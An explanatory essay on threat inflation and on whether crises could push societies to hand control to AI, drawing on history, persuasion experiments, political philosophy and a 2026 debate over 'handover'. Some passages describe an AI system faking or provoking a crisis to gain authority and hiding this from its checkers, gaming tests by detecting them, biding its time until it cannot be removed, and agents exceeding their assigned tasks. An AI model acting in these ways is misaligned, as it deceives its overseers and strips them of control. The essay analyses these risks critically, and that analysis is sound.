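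Threat inflation means treating something as an emergency without good grounds. Treating something as an emergency can be reasonable, for example during an invasion. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) gives four signs of threat inflation, any one of which is enough: claims more extreme than disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case claims across a series of unrelated questions, a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence, and circular reasoning.

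Someone who wants to profit from a crisis can do so in several ways, and each leaves different evidence:

| | What the person does | Example on the power grid | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | Carries out an attack and blames someone else | Officials have their own agents black out a city | Evidence of who did it |
| Provoking | Goads a real enemy into attacking | The government secretly hacks a rival's grid and waits for the reply | Evidence of who struck first |
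| Exaggerating | Makes a danger sound worse or more certain than it is | The supplier reports ordinary faults as attacks | The original fault records |
| Exploiting | Uses a real crisis to get powers it does not call for | Ministers extend the AI's authority to policing | A comparison of the powers with the danger |

Exploiting a crisis doesn't count as inducing one. Hitler's government, for example, exploited the Reichstag fire of 1933, regardless of who set it. Exploitation is also the hardest tactic to stop by exposing it, because there may be nothing secret about it.

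### The explosion at Mukden

On the evening of 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army set off a small explosion on the railway their force guarded near Mukden, in the Chinese region of Manchuria. It damaged about a metre and a half of the line, and a train passed over the spot soon afterwards without difficulty. The army blamed the Chinese, took Mukden within a day and controlled most of Manchuria within five months. Two of the planners had hoped to provoke Chinese troops into attacking, but they decided to stage an attack when Tokyo sent a general to restrain them.

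Japan's cabinet adopted a policy of not expanding the conflict, but the army continued its operations, according to the National Diet Library's *Manchurian Incident of 1931*. The cabinet fell in December. In February 1932, the rival Seiyūkai party, which promised economic recovery and an aggressive policy in China, won about 300 of the 466 seats in the lower house, up from 174 two years earlier. In May, assassins killed the new prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. No party politician led a Japanese government again until after the Second World War.

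Historians usually treat the assassination as the beginning of the end of parliamentary democracy in pre-war Japan. *When Democracy is Not Enough* (Akami, 2013) argues that the February election was just as important, because voters endorsed the aggression. But the election is a poor measure of how the explosion affected opinion, because Japan was in the Great Depression and Akami also mentions censorship, coercion and bribery during the campaign. The army's commander in Manchuria thought the press had turned against China even before the explosion, according to Sato's *Military Authorities' Newspaper Policy and Understanding of the Tone of the Press*. The officers seem to have used existing anger more than they created fear.

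Newspapers could have questioned the army's story, but they had a commercial reason not to. Uchiyama (2019), in *The Reporter*, explains that the major dailies stirred up enthusiasm for the war to gain readers. The army had also planned how to win the papers over, and Sato says it appeased them at first instead of pressuring them. A contemporary report in Time said that the Tokyo Asahi was the only paper that tried to present the opposing view, and that the War Department held up its despatches.

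Outsiders investigated too late to make much difference. In October 1932, a League of Nations commission rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, without saying who had caused the explosion. By then the army had set up a puppet state in Manchuria. The US State Department's history of the incident still describes the officers' guilt as a suspicion, although Japan's parliamentary library states it as fact.

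The officers gained power by starting a war that the cabinet could not stop, and public support came afterwards. Later in the 1930s, as corruption discredited the parties, the army and the bureaucracy came to look clean, fair and competent by comparison, according to Akami. (Albania's prime minister made a similar case for his AI minister.)

### Iraq's weapons

The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 is a disputed example of exaggeration. Kaufmann argues that President George W. Bush's administration had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since early 2001 and later chose whatever intelligence helped to justify doing so. Officials said in 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, but American and British agencies thought Iraq would need at least four or five years to produce the material for a bomb. Officials also pointed to aluminium tubes that they said were only really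 suitable for enriching uranium, although government analysts had already concluded otherwise. Bush said Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa, a claim that Kaufmann traces to forged documents.

Chemical and biological weapons are a less clear case. Many experts thought before the war that Iraq might well have such programmes, so officials exaggerated mostly by claiming to be certain.

Other accounts put more of the blame on faulty intelligence. A commission that Bush appointed concluded in 2005 that intelligence agencies had been wrong about almost everything concerning Iraq's weapons, and it found no evidence that politicians had pressed them to change their conclusions. But the commission had no authority to examine how politicians used those conclusions. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

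Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, argues that the story of lies and exaggeration is too simple, because what Bush said was well within the normal range of American debate about national security, on the left as well as the right. If Robin is correct, people can inflate a threat without plotting to. Officials who sincerely expect the worst may talk about danger in the usual way and convince themselves along with everyone else.

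In polls that Kaufmann collected, support for invading Iraq was 74% in November 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September. It had dropped to about 50% by August 2002, when the administration stepped up its campaign for war, and then rose to 66% by March 2003. So the campaign may have added about 16 points, but it didn't restore support to its earlier peak. Support for invading without the United Nations or allies rose more, from 20% in June 2002 to 55% in March 2003. But 25 of those 35 points came before the end of August, so the later campaign probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

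Beliefs about the danger were much further from the evidence. Depending on the poll, 45% to 66% of Americans thought Saddam had helped the 11 September attackers, and in one poll 69% thought Iraq already had nuclear weapons.

The campaign also changed who could decide to go to war. In October 2002, 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to let the president use force against Iraq, and many of them gave the nuclear threat as a main reason. In 2020, President Donald Trump's administration cited this authorisation as part of its legal justification for killing an Iranian general. Congress did not repeal the authorisation until December 2025, long after the fall of the government that supposedly had the weapons.

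### Why nobody corrected the claims in time

Kaufmann gives five reasons why public debate failed to correct the claims about Iraq. The administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq in its region to whether Iraq would attack Americans. It also controlled the intelligence and could choose what to publish. People tend to believe a president over outside critics on foreign policy. The press, independent experts and the opposition did too little to challenge the claims. Finally, the shock of 11 September had made people less sceptical. Only this last reason was specific to that time, so Kaufmann thinks similar failures could happen again. In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann debated how well this account explains the failure.

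Money can also distort debates about danger. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that ambitious American security policies benefit concentrated interests, while the costs are spread so widely that few people organise against them. In the grid example, renewing the law might cost each household the price of a coffee and earn the supplier hundreds of millions, so the supplier would send lobbyists to the hearing but households probably wouldn't.

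### Who would gain from a surrender to AI?

A government might gain from inducing a crisis because an AI system could give it power with fewer checks. Ministers could say that the system had chosen which districts to black out, and that nobody should interfere with it during an emergency. But such a government would probably want to keep secret control of the system, which would make this a power grab by people even if it looked like a surrender to AI. It could become a real surrender later if the government came to depend on the system and couldn't take the power back either.

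A company that supplies the system could gain a contract that is almost impossible to cancel. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an extreme scenario in which a few AI companies control so much of the economy that they can punish a country by cutting off its access, much as workers can with a general strike. Instead of staging an attack to win such a contract, a company could publish only its most alarming estimates, as Kaufmann says the Bush administration did.

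An AI system could in principle also create a crisis to gain authority for itself. Carvalho describes an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the US government a plan for paying off the national debt and warns that any deviation will wreck the economy. The government deviates, the economy collapses, and the yogurt, which had expected this, demands supreme power in return for a rescue. Carvalho thinks it is more illuminating to read the yogurt as a stand-in for the human elite that AI will make powerful.

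To bring about a surrender this way, an AI system would need a reason to seek authority, perhaps because authority would help it achieve another goal. It would have to be able to cause or fake a crisis and hide what it had done from the people and other AI systems that check its records. It would also have to predict how officials would react when frightened, since they might shut it down.

This is still a hypothesis. Carvalho's example is fiction, and the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed tested individual parts of the scenario, such as strategic deception. This evidence doesn't show that an AI system has ever created a crisis to gain authority, but it doesn't rule that out either.

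An AI system could exaggerate a threat without having power as a goal. Suppose a grid operator considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a false alarm and builds the system to weigh them that way. If *p* is the chance that an attack is under way, the system should raise the alarm when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1%. Among alarms close to that threshold, about 99 in 100 would be false. The system would be working as the operator intended, but a minister who reported the number of alarms as the number of attacks would badly mislead parliament.

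### Do AI companies sell fear?

Critics accuse AI companies of playing up the dangers of their own technology to gain an advantage. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that would benefit it.

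Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. Another reply is that people with no AI product to sell give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Both sides could be partly right, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. Its motive is a reason to check the evidence but doesn't show that the evidence is wrong. The warning's recommendation also matters. If a company says that AI is too dangerous to release without outside tests, people who believe it will probably want to give AI less authority. A company that says only its own AI can stop attackers who use AI is asking people to give AI more authority, which could contribute to a surrender. Chin and colleagues'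 concern that sellers may have exaggerated military threats is closer to that case than most of the argument about extinction is.

### How persuasive is AI?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and then rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

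The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. This suggests that audiences may not notice by themselves when a threat is exaggerated.

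AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the professionals increased it by 7 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

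All of these people had agreed to take part in a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday life. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

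The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was small but statistically significant. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. Those who did changed their minds much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Participants with the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it. Still, a company could push harder than Velez and colleagues did, for example by training a model to persuade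 instead of just instructing it to.

### From an opinion to an emergency

Persuading someone that the country is under attack is different from persuading them to support a basic income, because a report of an attack can turn out to be false in a way that an opinion about policy can't. A chatbot promoting a policy can use a different argument with every user, but a plotter who invents an attack has to keep the story consistent across engineers, police, foreign governments and journalists. The emergency also has to seem real to many people at once to put pressure on the legislature.

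But a real crisis would remove one obstacle that the covert chatbot faced, because people would raise the subject themselves. During a month of blackouts, they would probably ask their chatbots who was responsible and what the government should do, and many of those conversations could be as long as the open one in the experiment. AI might therefore be much better at exaggerating an existing crisis than at inventing one, though neither experiment tested this.

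The effect of persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If it faded by the same amount each month for 10 months, between 9 and 10 points would remain after 90 days. The true figure is probably lower, since persuasion often fades fastest at first. But a plotter might need the effect to last only through one vote, and could repeat the persuasion before the next.

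If a few ministers and committee members make the decision, long private conversations with each of them could matter more than a small change in national opinion. The plotter might not need to persuade the public.

### What could stop such a scheme?

Rival sources of information are the most obvious protection against an invented or exaggerated crisis, but they help only if people come to trust them more than they trust the government before it acts. International inspectors worked in Iraq with little hindrance from December 2002 to March 2003 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, yet American support for the war kept rising and the invasion went ahead.

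Nobody can fake a large blackout, because everyone can see whether the lights are on. A plotter would have to lie about the cause, which is recorded in logs that the grid operator and the supplier control. Engineers from a neighbouring country could check those logs if the law gave them access before the vote.

Exposure is a better deterrent when the scheme needs many people or leaves a public trail. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes. But exposing a fraud doesn't necessarily undo its effects. If journalists proved after a year that officials had staged the grid attacks, the operator would still have no engineers, even if the officials went to prison.

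People also grow tired of warnings. The United States introduced a colour-coded scale of terrorist danger in 2002 and never lowered the national level to either of the two safest colours. A review in 2009 found widespread indifference to the scale, and the government abolished it in 2011. Someone who exaggerates a threat to win one vote may find it harder to win the next, although a single real attack could quickly restore the fear. Fatigue is also dangerous because people may ignore a true warning.

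Finally, a threat could turn people against AI. If they believed the attackers had used AI to break into the grid, many would want less of it in the control room, and a plotter would have to persuade them that the country's own system was different. Each new blackout is an argument for trying an AI system before the legislature has given it any authority, but once the system is in charge, another blackout suggests that it doesn't work. Its defenders would then do better to exaggerate the number of attacks it had prevented, which hardly anyone else could check.

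## Can handing control to AI under threat be justified, and is it voluntary?

A frightened society can consent to AI authority, just as a frightened patient can consent to surgery. This supports giving an AI system limited powers that people can take back, but it gives much less support to a permanent surrender, because those who vote for it also decide for those who vote against it and everyone born later. Supporters often argue that permanent surrender is better than extinction or defeat, which does little to justify it if people have a third option or can't tell in time whether the AI deserves their trust.

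### Agreements made in fear

In *Leviathan* (1651), written during the English Civil War, Thomas Hobbes argued that fear does not make an agreement void. He thought that without a government, people would live in constant fear of one another and would rationally agree to obey a ruler strong enough to protect them all. Since fear is the whole reason for this agreement, it can't also be a reason to cancel it. He even thought that someone who promises a thief money in exchange for their life owes the money unless the law cancels the debt.

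Few people now accept the example of the thief. A court would normally refuse to enforce a promise made at gunpoint, but it would hold a patient to the surgeon's bill, although the patient may have been just as afraid. The difference is that only the thief created the danger. So if foreign hackers keep blacking out the power grid in the invented country, its legislature can consent to 90 days of AI control over shutdowns. If the system's supplier had arranged the attacks, the same vote would be closer to a promise made at gunpoint. Fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, falls between the two cases, because the companies that might supply a benevolent AI to protect humanity are also among those building the technology people fear.

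Hobbes's ruler promises the subjects nothing. They contract only with one another, so the ruler can't break the contract, and an AI system would be in much the same position. But Hobbes set one limit that favours the public, which is that people must obey only as long as the ruler can protect them. If the AI system let the blackouts return, they would owe it nothing. (Whether they could still run the grid without it is another matter.)

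In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke denied that people can consent to absolute power. He argued that nobody can give away more power than they have. Since he thought human lives belonged to God, he held that nobody has the right to destroy their own life, and so nobody can give a ruler that right. Readers who don't share this belief can still accept that a voter has no right over other people's lives to give away. Locke also thought it foolish to accept an absolute ruler for the sake of safety. He compared people who do so to people who guard against polecats and foxes but are content to be "devoured by lions".

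Locke added that a legislature's power is delegated by the people and that it can't hand lawmaking to anyone else. But he allowed the executive to act without legal authority in an emergency if this served the public good. He would probably accept the 90-day law, since the AI system orders shutdowns under rules that the legislature wrote, but he would not accept an AI system that wrote the rules itself.

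John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion without the theology. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that others should normally leave a person's choices alone out of respect for that person's liberty, but that selling oneself into slavery ends that liberty. He concluded that freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill imagined something close to a benevolent AI, a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who manages all the affairs of a passive people. He objected that people who never make public decisions lose both the ability and the desire to think about them. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a similar unease about today's AI, prompted by things as small as seeing a speaker use slides that Claude had obviously written. Mill did accept a temporary dictatorship in an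 extreme emergency, provided the dictator used the power to remove whatever kept the nation from being free.

Mill, who worked for the East India Company for most of his career, also excused despotism over peoples he called barbarians, if the aim was to improve them. Someone could make the same excuse for a superintelligence that governs humans, but the way colonial governments used it is a good reason to be suspicious.

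All three arguments start from individuals, so they need some stretching to cover a majority that chooses for others:

| | People who voted against | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Bound, because by joining the vote they agreed to accept its result | Bound for as long as the ruler, or a successor the ruler names, protects them |
| Locke | Bound by ordinary laws, but no majority can grant absolute power | Not bound by their parents' agreement, since they consent for themselves as adults |
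| Mill | The majority may restrict them only to prevent harm to others | He didn't discuss them here, but they would lose a freedom they never had the chance to use |

Mill's rule gives less protection to dissenters than it seems to. Someone who insists on human control of the grid may be putting their neighbours' electricity at risk, so the majority can claim that overruling them prevents harm.

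Parliaments bind dissenters every time they pass a law, and most people accept this partly because the losing side may win next time. Surrendering control to AI takes that chance away from dissenters and from future generations, who inherit constitutions they never voted for but can at least amend them. Supporters can reply that extinction would leave no future generations to make choices. This reply seems right if the danger is real and nothing milder would avert it, so the case for surrender depends heavily on how dangerous the world is.

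### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the most developed argument that the danger could be very great. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom credited luck more than care.

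His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he called its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited capacity to prevent crimes, the world has limited capacity to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, which for a few include a wish to destroy. By devastation he meant destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

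Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and an electric current. If one person in a million used it, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 attackers, and a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Because ordinary policing would fail in such a world, Bostrom described a system that might be adequate, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and human officers decide what to do about anything suspicious. He did not claim that this "vulnerable world hypothesis" was true, only that nobody should be confident it is false.

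This argument extends easily to AI authority. People can't watch 8 billion others, and if an attack takes seconds, an officer may not have time to decide. AI could also make the missing global cooperation possible. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, suggests that the United States and China might trust suitably designed AI systems to keep an agreement that neither would trust the other's leaders to keep. A reader commenting on the post argues that human control of ever more powerful weapons would probably annihilate humanity within a few hundred years. If the annual risk were 1%, for example, the chance of surviving 300 years would be about 5%.

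But the authority would be dangerous too. If it cut the annual risk of an attack from 1% to 0.1%, but had a 1% chance each year of turning on the people it protected, they would be slightly worse off. Bostrom accepted that surveillance this thorough could help entrench a tyranny. His hypothesis also supports much stronger enforcement in general, and humans could stay in command of a good deal of it, as they do in his example.

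Superintelligence might also be the black ball. In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect that building it with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The hypothesis would then support monitoring computer chips and the companies that use them, and it would be an argument against putting superintelligence in charge of other, less dangerous technologies.

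### The handover debate of 2026

The writer Scott Alexander published the best-known defence of handover, "Against Against Handover", in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, explains that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes this. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that putting aligned AI systems (ones whose goals fit what people want) in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

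Alexander sketches five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little except protect people from violence, theft and fraud. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands Alexander to favour God. On this reading, if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction for humanity, with a prompt such as "please arrange the world as you see fit".

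Teslo, a scientist and writer, asks what democracy would mean in a world where humans had handed control to AI, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. People would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Her objection would hold even if the AI kept everyone happy, because being well looked after is different from governing themselves. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, applies the point about consent to the whole project of building machines that can replace people, which he says nobody voted for or would vote for.

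Much of the argument in late November concerned Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control once AI was clearly better than they were at preventing disasters. According to Mills, Amodei told the New York Times in February that people would really want AI to take over the decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The same month, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

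Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports him as saying that neither efficiency nor security could ever justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the reply consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

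Amodei's remark about life-critical cases is compatible with his denial if he meant delegation. A hospital that lets AI adjust drug doses can return that task to its doctors, as long as it still employs some. His remark about weapons is harder to reconcile with refusing to trade self-determination for security, because a country whose enemies had autonomous weapons might not dare to give up its own.

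Rival executives said people should stay in charge. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither remark explains how people would control systems far more capable than themselves. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei's complaint about slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

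Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, has made a fuller case against handover. He argues that the AI industry has quietly accepted that machines will take growing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his view that people agree on this because they find it inevitable rather than good. Ball thinks they have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. He says someone who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected systems like today's to cause much more unemployment than they have. He concedes that if AI-run companies began to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

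Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, acknowledges that protecting individual autonomy sometimes means less security and economic growth, and he would protect it anyway. He accepts collective action against a small class of serious risks but wants it to be as narrow as possible, which might not be enough in a vulnerable world.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most opponents of handover have no workable plan. He argues that the proposed alternatives are either worse than handover or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

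Nobody has measured how common support for handover is. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of the view, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, but she was relying on conversations and had been in San Francisco for only three weeks. Ball told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects handover thinks it would be good. Williams calls it mainstream among effective altruists, who have considerable influence in AI safety. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed it. None of them claims that the public likes the idea.

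### How much of the case depends on threat?

Some arguments for handing control to AI don't depend on a threat. Alexander's godlike AI would govern better than people do, so he would prefer it even in a peaceful world. Mills says supporters also often make a comparison with self-driving cars. If the cars are safer, people should drive less, whether or not there is a war.

Other supporters see handover as the lesser evil. Teslo describes a man at one of the big AI companies who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was "much better" than what he feared most, "that we might all die". Kokotajlo's main example is an arms race towards superintelligence that is about to escalate into a third world war. Leaders put AI in charge of military strategy and diplomacy because they expect to do worse themselves. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* likewise assumes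 that people would hand over control mainly because they feared a rogue superintelligence or a rival company that was about to build one. Amodei's remark about autonomous weapons follows the same reasoning, with defeat as the outcome to avoid.

A rough calculation shows how much the case for handing over control depends on the size of the threat. Suppose ruin is worth 0, a future that humans control is worth 1, and a good handover is worth 0.8, because people would be safe but no longer govern themselves. If the AI system asked to take over has a 70% chance of being trustworthy, and an untrustworthy one means ruin, then handover is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. If the chance of ruin under human control is 10%, keeping control is worth 0.9, much more than handover. Handover becomes the better choice only when that chance rises above 44%.

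If handover is worth 1.5 instead, because a superintelligence would cure diseases and end poverty, it scores 1.05 and beats human control even if there is no danger. People who disagree about handover may therefore disagree about the size of the threat or about the value of self-rule, and evidence about one won't settle the other. For people who value self-rule highly, the decision depends almost entirely on the estimated danger, so anyone who wants them to accept handover has a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger.

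### Are handover and ruin the only choices?

The man Teslo quotes also said that "we cannot stop" superintelligence at this point. Without that claim, his argument fails, because people could then avoid both extinction and handover. Suppose the chance of ruin on the present course is 60%, and governments could agree on a pause that lowers it to 30% but delays some of AI's benefits:

| | Chance of avoiding ruin | Value if ruin is avoided | Overall |
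|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with humans in charge | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Hand over to AI | 70% | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Pause | 70% | 0.9 | 0.63 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how handover can be much better than the present course and still be the wrong choice. To justify handover in this example, its supporters would need to show that cheating would reduce a pause's chance of avoiding ruin to below about 62%.

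Bensinger and colleagues think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. It's uncertain whether governments would agree to one, especially since it's hard to verify what a rival is doing with AI. But "we cannot stop" is a prediction about what people will choose, and it becomes more accurate as more of them believe it. Teslo says some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. They seem to think a pause is desirable but doubt that anyone will arrange it.

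In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticises a related plan that Alexander wants to keep open. Under this plan, the more careful AI companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it only just before a less careful company catches up. Buterin replies that this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate through AI, since both plans assume that "we are the good guys" and must get there first. If each company reasons this way, the careful ones help create the race they give as their reason for hurrying.

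People could also build very capable AI and try to keep control of it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, would use AI systems to monitor others and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the present course and would need a cap on the speed of progress, which he doesn't know how to impose. A critic in the discussion below Kokotajlo's post suggests relying on many competing AI systems with checks and balances, much as a company's owners rely on employees who could collectively ruin it but have little reason to. None of these options is ready to use, including handover, which needs a fully aligned superintelligence.

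### Could people know in time whether to trust it?

Alexander's argument for the God version depends on people first satisfying themselves that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo doubts they ever could. Kokotajlo's distinction between two kinds of handoff shows why this is hard. In a trust handoff, AI systems could seriously harm people if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions, perhaps with a human who approves whatever they recommend. A system could be safe to trust and still be a bad decision-maker. Kokotajlo compares such a system to a chief executive who never lies to the board and would leave if dismissed, but who takes the organisation in a direction the board never wanted.

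Tests help only if untrustworthy systems fail them. Suppose half of all candidate systems are trustworthy, and that every trustworthy system passes a test while only a fifth of the others do. A system that passes then has an 83% chance of being trustworthy. If the untrustworthy ones can detect that they are being tested and 90% of them pass, that chance is 53%, barely higher than the 50% before the test.

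A good record at work has the same weakness. If the AI system on the invented country's grid handles 90 days of shutdowns well, the legislature learns that it is competent, but learns much less about what it would do once nobody could remove it, because a system waiting for that moment would have the same record. Ball notes that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents acted beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated. People discovered this while they could still respond, which they might not be able to do after surrendering control.

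In the same discussion, one reader argues that it may well be a good idea to give up control while there is still a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming, because the alternatives are worse. Another urges people not to treat trusting untrustworthy AI as reasonable just because it will probably happen. By the calculation above, the first reader is right if the danger is high enough and every other option is poor. But handing over control then means accepting a 30% chance that the AI is untrustworthy, and voters who heard only that the AI would save them have not consented to that risk.

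*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* offers some comfort by suggesting that the AI systems might hand decisions back later, so people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions. That would make the handover more like the temporary dictatorship that Mill accepted. But if people can regain power only when the AI agrees, the handover remains a surrender for as long as the AI wants.

### Is a crisis a bad time to decide?

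In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects much of the governance of advanced AI to be "built in a state of crisis". Ball describes one urgent problem following another, starting with the software flaws that AI systems found in October, and worries that this makes it hard to think about where society is going. People making decisions in a crisis have less time to test a system, and may hear about the danger mainly from those who gain from the response. The surrender of control also tends to outlast the fear that prompted it, which usually fades within months.

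Delaying the handover of control can also do harm. Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect powerful people to trust AI systems too early but let them make decisions too late, so that waiting for human approval delays solutions to problems AI could already handle. People also make mistakes in calm times, such as ignoring a warning because nothing has gone wrong yet. Someone who has just lived through a month of blackouts may judge the danger more accurately than someone who never has.

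Still, a threat rarely justifies a transfer of control that is both urgent and permanent. A danger that will pass, such as a wave of attacks on the grid, can justify temporary powers at most. A danger that will last for centuries, such as the one Bostrom describes, might justify permanent powers, but it usually leaves time to test an AI system, hold an election and reconsider the question. The main exception would be a race that somebody is about to win for good, for example if a hostile state were months away from a superintelligence that nobody could resist. Most of the evidence that the threat was this close would probably come from intelligence agencies and AI companies, and voters would have no good way to check it.

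## What signs would show that a crisis is leading to a surrender of control?

The clearest signs would be that the people supervising an AI system stop catching its mistakes and that nobody could do the work without it. Changes in opinion, political speech and law might come earlier, but they also occur in many emergencies that end normally. No surrender of control to AI has occurred, so nobody has validated any set of signs against a real case.

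In the invented country with the failing grid, an observer could look for these signs:

| Sign | How to measure it | Who holds the data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion: trust in officials falls while support for AI decisions rises | Ask the same people both questions every month | Polling organisations | The other party won an election, or people have seen AI work well |
| Rhetoric: leaders say only AI is fast enough | Count the claim in speeches and note what time limit they give | Parliament and the press | For some decisions it is true |
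| Rhetoric: leaders call debate a danger | Count the claim in speeches | Parliament and the press | Public details could help the attackers |
| Law: the mandate has no end date or clear scope | Read the law | The legislature | Nobody knows how long the attacks will last |
| Law: secrecy and waived testing | List the withheld documents and skipped tests | The ministry and the supplier | Testing would take longer than the emergency allows |
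| Operations: engineers almost never override the system | Count overrides and plant test errors | The grid operator and the supplier | The system is accurate |
| Operations: human reviewers leave | Count qualified engineers on each shift | The grid operator | Other staff now do the reviewing |
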